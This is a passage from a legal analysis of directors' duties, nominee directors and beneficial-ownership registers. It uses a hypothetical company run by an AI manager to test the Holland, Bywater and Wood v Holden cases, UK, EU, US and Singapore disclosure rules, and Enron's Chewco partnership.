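The Paycheck structure was legal when the Hollands set it up. A judge had held in 1907 that the companies legislation then in force did not require directors to be human, and the Companies Act 1929 expressly recognised corporate directors. Lord Collins, citing a 2005 government paper, explained that Parliament introduced the rule requiring at least one human director so that somebody could be held to account. Each of the 42 companies would now need a human director alongside Paycheck Directors.

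The stricter rule that all directors must be human dates from 2015. Under the *Companies Act 2006, Section 156A*, appointing a company in breach of that rule is an offence, and the appointment is void. A company that purports to act as a director, or acts as a shadow director, still has any liability it would otherwise have.

The ban does not yet apply, although ministers brought the section into force for limited purposes on 4 March 2024. Mondaq's guide for company directors, *Directors and ECCTA 2023*, says the restrictions have no start date, and the Companies House timetable, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, updated on 5 August 2026, lists them without one. The planned ban is also only partial, because a UK company will still be able to serve as a director if all its own directors are human and have verified their identities.

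### What a company has that an AI lacks

Lord Hope observed that a company can act only through human beings. An AI manager also depends on people to train it, write its instructions and give it information. But Paycheck Directors could hardly disagree with Mr Holland, because his decisions were its decisions, whereas Harrow's AI did not follow every message from Ms Rao. In practice, an AI manager may be more independent of the person behind it than a corporate director with one active human is.

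Paycheck Directors owed duties to the 42 companies, and a liquidator could have sued it for breaking them. Mr Holland in turn owed duties to Paycheck Directors as its director, so the majority could attribute his acts to that office. Harrow's AI, by contrast, owes no duties and has no directors or other officers, so Ms Rao cannot have been carrying out duties as its director.

### Whether Holland would protect Ms Rao

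Ms Rao's lawyers could still draw two arguments from the judgment. Lord Hope's refusal to look for a guiding spirit applies to any claim that someone is a de facto director, whatever they acted through. A liquidator who proved only that Ms Rao was the mind behind the AI would be relying on a test that the majority rejected. Her lawyers could also adopt Lord Collins's caution and argue that Parliament should decide which people who configure AI systems, if any, owe directors' duties. Otherwise, the engineer who sets up a company's purchasing software might be at risk of liability.

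The liquidator would reply that the majority decided for Mr Holland because his acts belonged to his role in another legal person, which was itself the companies' director, and not simply because he acted through something else. Harrow has no such legal person as its director, so a court would have to attribute the decisions to a human, and the candidates are Ms Rao and Mr Cole. Ms Rao would say that the decisions were Mr Cole's because he signed the contracts. But his signature makes him responsible without showing that he alone acted as a director, and the registered director in Cavendish also signed what he was given. This argument poses little risk to an engineer who sets up purchasing software, because somebody else decides what the company should buy.

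Ms Rao might do better by pointing to her consultancy. If it is a company, she could say she wrote the standing instructions as its director, which would at least supply a second legal person. But Harrow never appointed the consultancy to its board, and in 2023 the High Court rejected a similar argument from a man who said he had acted only as a director of a company's parent. The judge distinguished Holland because the parent was not a director of the company, which left the man's conduct open to other interpretations. Even if Ms Rao's argument succeeded, the consultancy might itself be the de facto director, and the liquidator could then sue the business that received 60% of Harrow's profit.

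Holland therefore probably does not protect her. The majority's reasoning depends on an office that she does not hold, and the concern about separate legal personality that decided the case does not arise with an AI system. Even if Holland gives her no defence, the liquidator would still have to show, under Smithton, that she had taken on a director's functions, and a court that shared Lord Collins's caution might want clear evidence that she had set Harrow's policy.

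### Putting the AI inside a company

A proposal from Belgium would supply the missing legal person. Belgian companies cannot replace their human directors with AI systems. In *The (partial) replacement of human directors by AI-systems*, Florian Veys, a law student at Ghent University, describes a theoretical way round this, which he calls the "technique of incorporation". Someone places the AI system in a limited company created for the purpose, and the business then appoints that company to its board. In practice, the AI would act as the director. Belgian law requires a company that serves as a director to name a human as its permanent representative, so Veys accepts that the technique cannot remove people completely.

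The permanent representative gives a claimant the name of a human, but the proposal doesn't require that human to be the one who writes the AI's instructions. A representative who only passed on the AI's decisions would be in much the same position as Mr Cole.

In England, the technique could help Ms Rao. Suppose she forms a company, transfers the AI's rental contract and standing instructions to it, and becomes its only director. Harrow then appoints that company to its board alongside Mr Cole. This is legal today, and would remain so under the planned restrictions if she verified her identity. If she acted only as the new company's director, she would be in nearly the same position as Mr Holland, and a liquidator might have a claim only against a company whose sole asset is a software contract.

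She would have to give up her anonymity, because Harrow's record would name the new company and the new company's record would name her. She could avoid that by making a friend the new company's director and keeping the password herself. But she would then have no office to which a court could attribute her acts, and if the friend followed her instructions without thinking, she would be in the position Lord Clarke gave Mr Holland in his example.

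## Nominee directors in the Vass and Bywater cases

A friend who joined a board as a favour to Ms Rao and left the decisions to her would be a nominee director, an appointed director who acts on behalf of someone else. People have sold this service for decades. Some of the most detailed evidence about how it works comes from tax cases, because the country where a company owes tax can depend on where its decisions are really made.

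### Directors for hire

Being a nominee director is lawful. An investor may want a representative on the board, and a foreign owner may need a director who lives in the country. The nominee owes the company the same duties as any other director. The abuse begins when nominees lend only their names. Such nominees typically sign a power of attorney that lets the client act for the company, and sometimes an undated letter of resignation so that the client can remove them at any time.

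Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 residents, became known for this trade. Official Receiver v Vass (1999) concerned a Sark resident with more than a thousand directorships. It appears to be the same case that Piggott (1999) reported in *Stamping out the Sark Lark* under the director's name, Phil Crowshaw. By January 1999 Crowshaw had lent his name to 3,378 companies, which paid between £50 and £400 each. If he had worked 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, he could have given each company about 35 minutes a year.

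The High Court in Manchester disqualified him after one of these companies, the car hire firm Oldham Vehicle Contracts, collapsed with debts of £570,000. He offered no defence. Piggott notes that he had broken no law by taking on so many directorships, and that the courts condemned him for ignoring the responsibilities that came with them. A court also convicted him of five offences connected with a chemicals company of which he was a director, although he knew nothing about its activities.

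Talmai Morgan, the Guernsey regulator who brought a second case against Crowshaw, argued that accepting thousands of directorships shows that a person does not intend to do the job properly. The same could be said of more recent nominees such as Neville Taylor. According to the UK government notice *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*, a firm paid him to replace the directors of 12 companies that had stopped trading. He made little or no attempt to check their affairs or secure their records, and more than £7.6 million of their assets could not be traced.

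A ban punishes the nominee for neglecting the company but does not by itself identify the person behind him. To identify that person, a court has to look at how the company made its decisions.

### Central management and control

*Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), a High Court of Australia case, concerned four companies that profited from trading Australian shares. Three had directors in Switzerland, and the fourth, Hua Wang Bank, had directors in Samoa. The tax authority said Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, ran them all.

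Australia treats a company formed abroad as a resident if it does business in Australia and has its "central management and control" there. This means making the high-level decisions that set the company's policy and direction. The board usually makes those decisions, so a company ordinarily resides where its board meets.

The test comes from English law. In De Beers v Howe (1906), the House of Lords held that a company mining diamonds in South Africa was resident in England because its directors in London controlled its important business. The judges said that residence depends on how a company actually conducts its business, whatever its constitution provides. The House of Lords applied the same principle in Unit Construction v Bullock (1960), which concerned three companies with boards in Kenya. The parent company's board in London dictated their entire trading policy, and the Kenyan boards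 mostly recorded formalities. The companies were therefore resident in the United Kingdom, even though their constitutions did not authorise anyone to run them from London.

Gould's companies argued that their case was different because their boards had formally adopted his decisions. They said an outsider could have central management and control only if the outsider had a legal right to command the directors or ignored the board altogether.

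### The evidence against Gould

Justice Perram, the trial judge, set out the evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *Hua Wang Bank Berhad v Commissioner of Taxation* (2014). The companies' main witness was Peter Borgas, who sold corporate services from Neuchâtel, Switzerland. He and members of his family were the directors of the three companies with Swiss boards. Borgas testified that he made the decisions and that Gould only advised him.

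Their letters suggested the opposite. Borgas reported to Gould, asked him for information and apologised for putting an order on the wrong company's notepaper. Perram observed that clients do not "confirm" things to their advisers. The London accountants who handled the companies' money also checked Borgas's instructions with someone they called the client, and several documents had a note of the client's approval above what looked like Gould's signature. Gould even decided that one company should keep a dividend of £5,843.79 in sterling.

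Borgas complied quickly. When Gould sent him a nine-page fax about a share sale on 27 February 2001, Borgas replied the same day that he had signed the agreement. The minutes of two of the companies recorded little more than one board meeting a year besides the annual general meeting, and covered only formal matters such as approving the accounts. Bywater held no meetings, although it dealt in more than $11 million of Australian shares in 2003. Perram thought the thin minutes alone could point either way, presumably because a genuine owner of a small company might not keep proper minutes either.

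Perram gave more weight to how little Borgas knew. A week after signing the share sale, Borgas wrote to the accountants that he had rather "lost the plot" and was following instructions from "our mutual client". Perram called this devastating and said the letter alone would have convinced him that the companies were Gould's. In 2002 Borgas ordered the sale of 3 million shares while admitting he had no idea of their price. At trial, he could not remember even roughly how much one of his companies had committed to a flat in Dubai, or whether the builders had finished it.

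The bank's directors in Samoa knew even less. They worked for a firm that supplied directors to foreign clients, and they carried out every deposit and loan on Gould's instructions. Three employees testified that they would have refused to do anything unlawful or in breach of their duties. Perram gave this little weight, because people who knew nothing about the bank's interests could not have noticed a conflict with those interests. Nobody produced an example of a transaction they had refused.

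Gould had also hidden his ownership. A London company held the shares in one of the businesses for a company in the Cayman Islands, whose only recorded shareholder was Borgas. But the Cayman company's constitution let Gould appoint new members, who could then replace its directors, and a deed recorded that its shares belonged to him. The bank's 1994 licence application named Gould as its beneficial owner, but the court received it only after the trial, when Perram allowed the tax authority to reopen its case. An employee in Samoa had put Gould's name on a draft annual return by mistake, and testified that his boss had castigated him for it.

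Each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation. Advisers often propose transactions, busy directors sign things quickly, and some owners want privacy for lawful reasons. Concealment shows that someone had something to hide, but not who chose the shares. The case against Gould was strong because he supplied the decisions, approved the payments and owned the companies, while the people supposedly in charge could not explain what they had done.

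The High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the companies' appeals. Four of the five judges, in a joint judgment, said that even perfect paperwork would not have helped, because the directors had adopted Gould's decisions without thought. They saw no reason to treat an outsider who usurps a board's powers differently depending on whether the board holds no meetings or meets only to pretend to decide.

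### A board that took advice

The companies relied on Wood v Holden, which the Court of Appeal in England had decided ten years earlier. Ron and Gail Wood were selling a greetings card business, and their advisers at Price Waterhouse designed a scheme to reduce the tax. The scheme needed a Dutch company, Eulalia, whose only director was a trust company in the Dutch banking group ABN AMRO. Five days after the Woods' offshore structure acquired Eulalia in July 1996, Eulalia agreed to buy just under half of the shares in the business for £23.7 million. It sold them in October for about £30.8 million.

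The tax authority claimed about £12.3 million from the couple, arguing that Eulalia was really resident in the United Kingdom. The specialist tax tribunal found no evidence that the Dutch director had considered whether £23.7 million was a fair price. It held that a real decision requires a minimum of information, and that the couple had failed to prove that Eulalia's management was outside London.

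The High Court reversed that ruling, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006). Lord Justice Chadwick reasoned that the director had signed the documents and so must have decided to sign them. An ill-informed decision is still a management decision, even if the director could be sued for making it carelessly. There was no evidence that Price Waterhouse had dictated the outcome, and he thought it improbable that a major bank would let a client's advisers dictate to it. Sir Christopher Staughton added that the director had both the right and the power to refuse.

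The director in that case also seems to have taken the job more seriously than Borgas did. It normally had the head of its legal department review the documents, and it judged as independently as possible whether a deal was in the company's interests. Before the October sale, it received two written reports from Price Waterhouse and a recommendation to accept the offer.

### Influencing, dictating to and bypassing a board

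Chadwick distinguished between outsiders who influence a board, dictate to it or bypass it. An outsider who influences the board proposes or advises, but the directors still decide, so control stays with them. One who dictates to the board fixes the decision in advance, and the directors approve it as a formality. One who bypasses the board acts without it, as the London parent did with the Kenyan companies. Gould's companies wanted the law to treat dictation like influence, provided that the directors held a meeting.

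The Australian judges rejected this by asking why the directors had complied. They compared Gould's companies with the Norfolk Island trustee company in an earlier Australian case, Esquire Nominees. That company's directors followed detailed advice from accountants on the mainland, but the judge found that they did so because they thought the scheme was good for the trust's beneficiaries. The judge also found that they would have refused an instruction they considered improper or unwise. The High Court of Australia inferred that the case would have been decided differently if those directors had been willing to obey whether or not the instructions served the company's interests.

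The Australian court also said that if Wood v Holden allows directors to carry out instructions without actively considering the company's interests, Australian courts should not follow it. It doubted that the case went so far, since Eulalia existed for only two transactions, while Gould's companies traded for years. Even so, English law seems readier than Australian law to accept a poor decision as the board's own. But the High Court judge in Wood v Holden accepted that directors who sign "mindlessly", without even thinking about what the documents are, would be in a different position.

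### When the front can explain itself

Gould's arrangement failed largely because the people he used could not explain their decisions. An AI manager would rarely have that problem. Suppose Ms Rao tells Harrow's AI to lease a depot in Leeds. Within a minute, it could produce a 20-page paper with cost forecasts, three alternative sites and a conclusion that the lease is in Harrow's best interests. If she had told it to reject the lease, it might have argued against the lease just as persuasively.

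Good reasons are therefore much weaker evidence of independent judgment when an AI gives them. A court looking for proof that somebody had considered Harrow's interests would find plenty in the file, but all of it might have been written after the decision. An investigator could ask the same model to justify the opposite decision using the same documents. If it did so just as well, the original paper would be very weak evidence of why Harrow took the lease.

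Speed also becomes less useful as evidence about the director when the director is an AI, since an AI answers quickly whether or not anyone has told it what to conclude. But speed is still good evidence about the human who signs. If the records show that Mr Cole approved the Leeds paper 40 seconds after opening it, he cannot have read it.

Borgas's ignorance was decisive, but an AI can have every lease, invoice and price and still do as Ms Rao says. Being well informed would therefore no longer distinguish a real decision-maker from a front, though ignorance would still suggest a front. If Harrow's AI sold the firm's lorries without having been given a valuation, the logs could prove this more reliably than a witness's memory, provided they were complete and someone had kept them.

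The question of who first proposed a decision is easier to apply to an AI. A dated message from Ms Rao, followed by the AI's analysis, would be much like Gould's fax and Borgas's reply. If she put her wishes in the standing instructions instead, there would be no such sequence, and an investigator would have to trace each proposal back to the sentence that produced it.

It may even be easier to establish whether the board would have refused an improper instruction. Perram had to assess what the Samoan employees said they would have done, whereas an investigator with access to Harrow's AI could give a copy of it such instructions and see what it does. Most developers train their models to refuse plainly criminal requests, so a refusal to launder money would reveal more about the developer than about Harrow. A better test would be a lawful instruction that is bad for the company, such as to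 pay Ms Rao's consultancy £80,000 for a report that Harrow doesn't need. If the AI paid and wrote a convincing justification, it would be in much the same position as the directors in Samoa.

The comparison with AI holds best for concealment, because people do the concealing. An AI has no evident reason of its own to route profits through a consultancy or keep a name off the register. But a hidden controller who uses an AI needs fewer people to cooperate. Much of the evidence against Gould came from letters between Borgas and the accountants, who needed to know whose approval counted. Such letters are unnecessary if the software accepts instructions from anyone with the right password.

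### Mr Cole, Ms Rao and the person who sets policy

Mr Cole resembles Borgas if he signs without reading, and the Dutch director if he reads each paper, asks questions and sometimes says no. In the second case, on the reasoning in Wood v Holden, the decisions would be his even if he made them badly. The known facts suggest he is closer to Borgas, since he signs what the AI produces and there is no record of a refusal. Chadwick's assumption about major banks would not help him either, because nobody would think it improbable that a lone director had let someone else dictate to him.

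Ms Rao's messages look more like dictation than advice, because the AI followed nearly all of them. She would say that it weighed each one on its merits. The £80,000 test and the AI's reasons for not following the other two messages would help to settle that. If it rejected them because they would have cost Harrow money, that is some evidence that it used its own judgment.

Gould gave his companies a fresh instruction for each transaction, so his case is a weaker comparison for the 160 decisions on which she sent no message. An older Australian case, Koitaki Para Rubber Estates, is a closer one. A manager in Papua ran the company's plantations under a wide power of attorney, with full authority over growing, packing and exporting the rubber. The court still held that central management and control was in Sydney, because the board there closely supervised him and kept control of policy, finance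 and the company's general affairs.

Harrow's AI could be in the same position as the Papuan manager, choosing hauliers and agreeing leases by itself while Ms Rao sets the policy it works under. If so, her standing instructions are stronger evidence of central management than her messages, which may concern only individual deals. The comparison depends on how much of the policy she wrote and whether, like the board in Sydney, she kept watching the results and could step in. Her control of the password suggests she could step in.

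If an investigator established all this, a court applying the Australian approach would probably find that Ms Rao managed Harrow. An English court might hesitate, because Mr Cole could have refused to sign. The test was designed to determine where a company should pay tax, and meeting it would not make her liable for Harrow's debts. A liquidator would still have to prove that she was a shadow or de facto director, though largely with the same evidence. In Bywater and Wood v Holden, by contrast, the burden of proof fell on the taxpayers.

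### Singapore's rules

Singapore has tried to regulate nominee directors before a company fails. Its companies need at least one director who lives there, so foreign owners often hire one. Since 9 June 2025, under the Corporate Service Providers Act 2024, a person may act as a nominee director by way of business only if a registered corporate services firm arranges the appointment. The firm must first be satisfied that the person is fit and proper. Companies must also tell the registrar which of their directors are nominees and who they act for. The public can see which directors are nominees, but only government agencies can see who they act for.

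These rules might have caught someone like Crowshaw, because a firm would have had to vouch for a man with 3,378 companies. They would work less well at Harrow, because Singapore defines a nominee as a director who is accustomed or obliged to follow the directions, instructions or wishes of "any other person". If Mr Cole knew that the AI's decisions came from Ms Rao, he would have to name her. If he believed he was following only the AI, he could truthfully say he was following no other person, and the register would show him as an ordinary director.

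## Ownership registers and the duty to name who controls a company

Singapore's rule on nominees works only if a director knows that he is acting for somebody else. Many governments also require companies to name their beneficial owners, whoever sits on the board. The European Union defines a beneficial owner as "any natural person who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity" (quoted in Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership*, 2026). The words "or controls" matter most for Ms Rao because she owns no part of Harrow.

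### The five British conditions

The UK calls these people "persons with significant control", and companies have had to investigate and report them since 2016. Companies used to keep their own registers as well, but that duty ended on 18 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Draft updated statutory guidance on the PSC regime*, and the information now goes only to Companies House, the UK registrar. Under *Companies Act 2006, Schedule 1A*, a person has significant control if they meet at least one of five conditions:

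1. They hold, directly or indirectly, more than 25% of the company's shares.
2. They hold, directly or indirectly, more than 25% of its voting rights.
3. They have the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board.
4. They have the right to exercise "significant influence or control" over the company, or actually exercise it.
5. They have or exercise the same influence over a trust, or over a firm that is not a legal person, and the trust or firm meets one of the other conditions.

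Four shareholders with exactly a quarter each would all fall just short of the thresholds. Gateley's *The PSC regime is no longer new* points out that anyone with more than half the votes will usually meet the board condition too, because a simple majority can remove a director. The "significant influence or control" condition is for people whom the tests on shares, votes and board appointments miss.

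Anyone interpreting the phrase “significant influence or control” must have regard to the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026). Someone who can direct a company's activities has control, while someone who can ensure that the company generally does what they want has significant influence. Neither has to be seeking financial gain.

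A right counts even if its holder never uses it. The guidance gives the example of a person who can decide alone on the business plan, new borrowing or the choice of chief executive. A veto over the business plan can also count, but a veto that only protects minority shareholders against fundamental changes usually does not. The right can come from the company's constitution, a shareholders' agreement or any other agreement.

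People without any such right still qualify if they are significantly involved in managing and directing the company. The guidance mentions an outsider who regularly directs or influences a significant section of the board. This covers all shadow directors and some other people. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives the example of a relative who has stopped running the family firm but still approves its major financial decisions.

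Some roles do not by themselves count as control of a company, including those of professional advisers (such as management consultants), suppliers, customers, lenders, regulators and the company's own directors. This exception does not apply if the role differs significantly from its usual form, or is only one of several ways the person can influence the company.

### Ms Rao under each condition

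Ms Rao has no shares in Harrow. Her consultancy's 60% of the profit does not count as a shareholding, because Schedule 1A treats a right to profits as one only in companies without share capital, and Harrow has share capital. If the registered shareholder were holding the shares as her nominee, the Schedule would treat them as hers.

She has no votes either. She could meet the voting condition if a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes had agreed to use them as she directed, because the Schedule treats a right as held by whoever controls its use. Nothing suggests such an agreement at Harrow.

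Harrow's shareholders have the power to remove Mr Cole. Ms Rao can rewrite the AI's instructions overnight, which may affect the business far more than replacing Mr Cole would. But the AI has no seat on the board, so her password gives her no right to appoint or remove a director.

The case for significant influence or control is much stronger. Whether she has a right to exercise it depends on her agreement with Harrow. A clause giving her sole authority over the AI's instructions on borrowing and business plans would closely resemble the decision rights in the guidance. Her lawyers would argue that she doesn't decide alone, because Mr Cole has to sign. If she merely kept the password without anyone's agreement, she can steer Harrow but may have no right to do so.

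It would be easier to show that she actually exercises influence. Harrow nearly always followed her stated wishes, which seems to be what the guidance means by significant influence. Her consultancy work would not protect her if she also set policy, sent instructions on individual deals and controlled the password.

This condition also avoids much of the difficulty in calling her a shadow director, because it depends on whether she can get the company to do what she wants, even if Mr Cole has never heard of her. Most of the examples in the guidance are of people who influence boards or shareholders, and none involve software, but the examples are not meant to be exhaustive.

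The condition on trusts and firms might apply as well. If her consultancy is an ordinary English partnership, it is not a legal person, and she could qualify by controlling it. If it is a UK company, Harrow might have to name the consultancy, and anyone looking for Ms Rao would need to find the consultancy's own entry.

So she probably belongs on the register, but she will appear there only if somebody reports her, and at Harrow that job falls to Mr Cole. If he doesn't know about her, he will report whoever holds the shares and the entry will look complete. He might even have the AI prepare the form, following instructions she wrote.

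### The American test and its withdrawal

The United States had a similar rule for a short time. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. FinCEN's regulations gave four ways to have substantial control:

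- serving as a senior officer;
- having authority to appoint or remove a senior officer or a majority of the board;
- directing, determining or substantially influencing important decisions, such as those on major spending, significant debt and large contracts;
- having any other form of substantial control.

The rule on important decisions would probably have covered an American Ms Rao. A company could not have avoided the rule on senior officers by naming an AI chief executive, because any individual who held such a post or exercised its authority counted as a senior officer.

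In an interim rule on 26 March 2025, FinCEN exempted US companies from beneficial ownership reporting (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). A final rule took effect on 14 August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the exemption as permanent and sets out FinCEN's plan to delete the information it already holds on US persons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. Foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report their foreign owners.

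The law firm Butler Snow suggests in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the exemption for domestic companies may not be permanent. It is an agency rule, so a later government could presumably reverse it, although companies would have to report the deleted information again. For now, an American company with an AI manager does not have to tell FinCEN who controls it. Any Delaware record under the state's draft law would be separate.

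### The international standard and the EU regulation

Most countries' rules follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. It strengthened its standard on companies, Recommendation 24, in March 2022, after reviews found that countries were generally doing too little to prevent the misuse of companies. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) explains that countries must now require companies to hold adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on their beneficial owners. A public body must hold the information too, unless the country has an equally efficient alternative.

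The revised standard lets countries license nominees, prohibit them, or make them disclose their status and the person they act for. CFATF's *Revision to Recommendation 24, Part IV* (2024), from the FATF's Caribbean affiliate, defines a nominator as someone who issues instructions to a nominee "directly or indirectly", which could cover instructions that pass through an AI. The nominee has to be an individual or a legal person, so at Harrow it would be Mr Cole, but he could not disclose a nominator he had never heard of.

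The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply from 10 July 2027. Its ownership threshold is 25% or more, so the four equal shareholders who do not meet the British share condition would all be beneficial owners. The Commission can lower the threshold for riskier types of company.

Under the regulation, a right to a share of profits can also count as an ownership interest. Hogan Lovells explains that a company calculates indirect interests by multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership and adding the results. If Harrow were an EU company and Ms Rao owned half of her consultancy, her indirect share of the profit would be 30%, above the threshold. It is unclear whether a consultancy fee counts as an ownership interest just because it is calculated from profit. If it does, she could be a beneficial owner even without proof that she had sent any messages.

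Companies must also look for people who control them by means other than ownership. The European Union's *Article 51 Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024) requires them to do this "independently of and in parallel to" their search for owners. Harrow would therefore have to look for such people even if it had found a shareholder with 80% of the company. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) defines control as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions. Since a possibility is enough, Ms Rao's password would be evidence that she had control even in a year when she never used it.

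### Recording a manager when nobody else can be found

Some companies have no owner above the threshold, and others claim not to. Many anti-money-laundering rules then call for identifying a senior manager instead. Mondaq's *CBN guidance on ultimate beneficial ownership of legal persons* describes the process for Nigerian financial institutions, which first look for people with a controlling ownership interest. If there are none, or there is doubt, they look for people who control the company in some other way. If that also fails, they identify whoever holds the senior management positions.

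Suppose Harrow tells its bank that no human controls it and that its senior manager is an AI. The bank cannot verify a program's identity, and the check is meant to find a human, so under the fallback it would probably record Mr Cole, who signs whatever the AI produces. Harrow could also easily keep Ms Rao's name off the form by claiming that the AI makes its own decisions.

The EU regulation reduces this problem. A company that cannot identify a beneficial owner must say so, justify it, and separately give the details of its senior managers. These managers must be natural persons, and the regulation does not treat them as beneficial owners merely because the company could not identify one. In the UK, a company that finds no person with significant control states that it has none. If such a company also advertises an AI manager, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

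### What registers and identity checks have found

Public registers seem to deter some buyers. In 2022 the UK announced a law requiring offshore companies that owned British property to name their ultimate owners. *The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compared purchases by companies from tax havens with those by other foreign companies. Purchases from havens fell relative to the rest, even after the researchers excluded the havens that Russians favoured, so sanctions on Russians probably do not explain the decline.

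But a register can deter buyers without identifying the owners who remain. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) studied 152,000 properties in England and Wales held by overseas entities. Essential information on the owners was missing or closed to the public for 71% of these properties, as reported in the International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data*. Even law enforcement agencies lacked this information for 35% of the properties.

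The main UK register has had similar gaps. Transparency International UK identified 65,000 firms that appeared to be breaking the rules by naming an offshore company as their controller. According to Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register*, people can also arrange trusts so that the real owner stays off the register, despite a provision meant to prevent this.

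Until identity checks became compulsory in November 2025, the register relied on what companies reported, with no proof that the people named existed. Controllers were slow to comply. By the end of June 2026, 55% of directors but only 42% of persons with significant control had confirmed their identity to the registrar, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). Companies House had by then sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance, according to data Spotlight on Corruption obtained through a freedom of information request (*Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, 2026).

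Compliance had improved a great deal by November, to around 90% of live companies, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), which also credits the checks with more than 75,000 corrections to personal data. The registrar has also verified more than 12 million appointments. That figure counts a person once for each post, as Salvador notes in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026), so Crowshaw, the Sark nominee, could have added thousands to the total by himself.

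*Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026) found that making the checks compulsory raised verification by 46.2 percentage points among beneficial owners who were also directors. It also led to avoidance. Companies became 5.4 to 12.6 percentage points more likely to use a loophole that let them postpone the checks by up to a year. Many owners abroad were verified through a professional firm rather than directly, and the riskiest tenth of those firms handled 40.7% of such cases.

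The first prosecutions brought by the Insolvency Service, a government agency, ended in September 2026 with fines of £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. The agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) says that two directors had kept acting without verifying their identities and a third had let a colleague do the same. All three were already on the public record, so the prosecutors did not have to uncover a hidden controller.

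None of these results measures how often the person on the register makes the decisions. Mr Cole and Harrow's shareholders could all pass the identity checks, and Ms Rao would have no appointment to verify. Naming her consultancy would not help much yet, because CMS reports that the checks do not cover companies registered as directors or controllers. Bomare and colleagues recommend monitoring suspicious patterns of ownership that identity checks cannot detect.

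Companies House could also require any company with an AI manager to name everyone who can change its standing instructions. Mr Cole would then have to find out who had the password before he signed the form. People could still lie, but a false answer would be much easier to disprove than a claim about who has "significant influence", since the software provider should have records of who changed the instructions.

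### Making the person who profits pay

Even once Ms Rao is identified, she might not be liable. Suppose her instructions were vague, she sent no message about the decision that ruined Harrow, and nobody can explain why the AI made it. In *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, Kanojia calls this kind of situation an "accountability void", in which a human profits from the system but nobody has the causal role or state of mind that liability requires. One response would be to make that human pay without proof of fault.

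Kanojia identifies the beneficiary but puts the burden on the directors. If an AI system did something that would have made a human officer liable for breach of duty, a court would presume the directors had been negligent. They could rebut this by showing they had proper controls, procedures for escalating problems and a risk analysis. Companies would also set a capped indemnity in advance and carry out board-level audits. At Harrow, Mr Cole would probably lose, and Ms Rao's consultancy would keep its 60%.

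Kanojia chose to hold directors liable partly to preserve limited liability, which was never meant to excuse directors from their own duties. A rule that held everyone who profits liable would take that protection away from ordinary shareholders, including pension savers who have never heard of the AI. It would also cover lenders who share in the profits and miss anyone who controlled a company without profiting from it.

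The argument for making beneficiaries liable is that they have a reason to let the AI take risks if they receive most of the gains and creditors bear the losses. A narrower rule could cover only people who both profit from the company and can change the AI's instructions, and could cap their liability at what they received. Accounting rules use a similar test, combining power and financial returns, to determine which companies belong in a group's accounts.

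If Ms Rao's consultancy had received £300,000 and Harrow collapsed owing £500,000, the rule would require her to repay up to £300,000. A lender with no access to the AI would owe nothing. The developer also earns money from Harrow and can alter the model, so the rule would need an exception for ordinary suppliers. A claimant would no longer have to prove that Ms Rao was at fault, but would still have to find her and show that she had the password.

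## Enron's Chewco and the accounting test of control

Accountants have to decide who controls a company because its debts and losses belong in the controller's accounts. Suppose a haulier sets up a second company, which borrows £10 million and buys lorries for the haulier to use. If the haulier controls the second company, the haulier generally has to publish consolidated accounts, which present the two as one business with £10 million of debt. If somebody else controls the second company, the haulier's accounts leave out that debt, and lenders may think the haulier is much safer than it is. The haulier's auditor therefore has to form a view on control every year, long before any liquidator does.

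The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had left a partnership called Chewco out of its accounts.

### Who ran Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, a pension fund for public employees in California, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron did not have to show JEDI's debt on its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and offered to arrange a buyout of CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless a new independent partner took that share, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI.

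Chewco became the new partner. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written for Enron's board, describes how Chewco's manager was chosen. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, first proposed to manage it himself. Lawyers advised that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper took the job instead. Kopper reported to Fastow but was junior enough that Enron could leave his name out of its shareholder documents.

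On paper, Kopper managed Chewco's general partner, the partner that runs the business. He also controlled its limited partner, which mainly supplies money, until he transferred that interest to his domestic partner, William Dodson, in December 1997. While Kopper was negotiating with Enron on Chewco's behalf, Fastow told Enron's own negotiator that he was pushing too hard.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that Fastow had secretly controlled both Chewco and Kopper. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Fastow, Kopper received about $1.5 million in management fees and shared them with Fastow, mainly through cheques to Fastow's family. The Department of Justice announced that Kopper pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges in August 2002 and agreed to give up $12 million.

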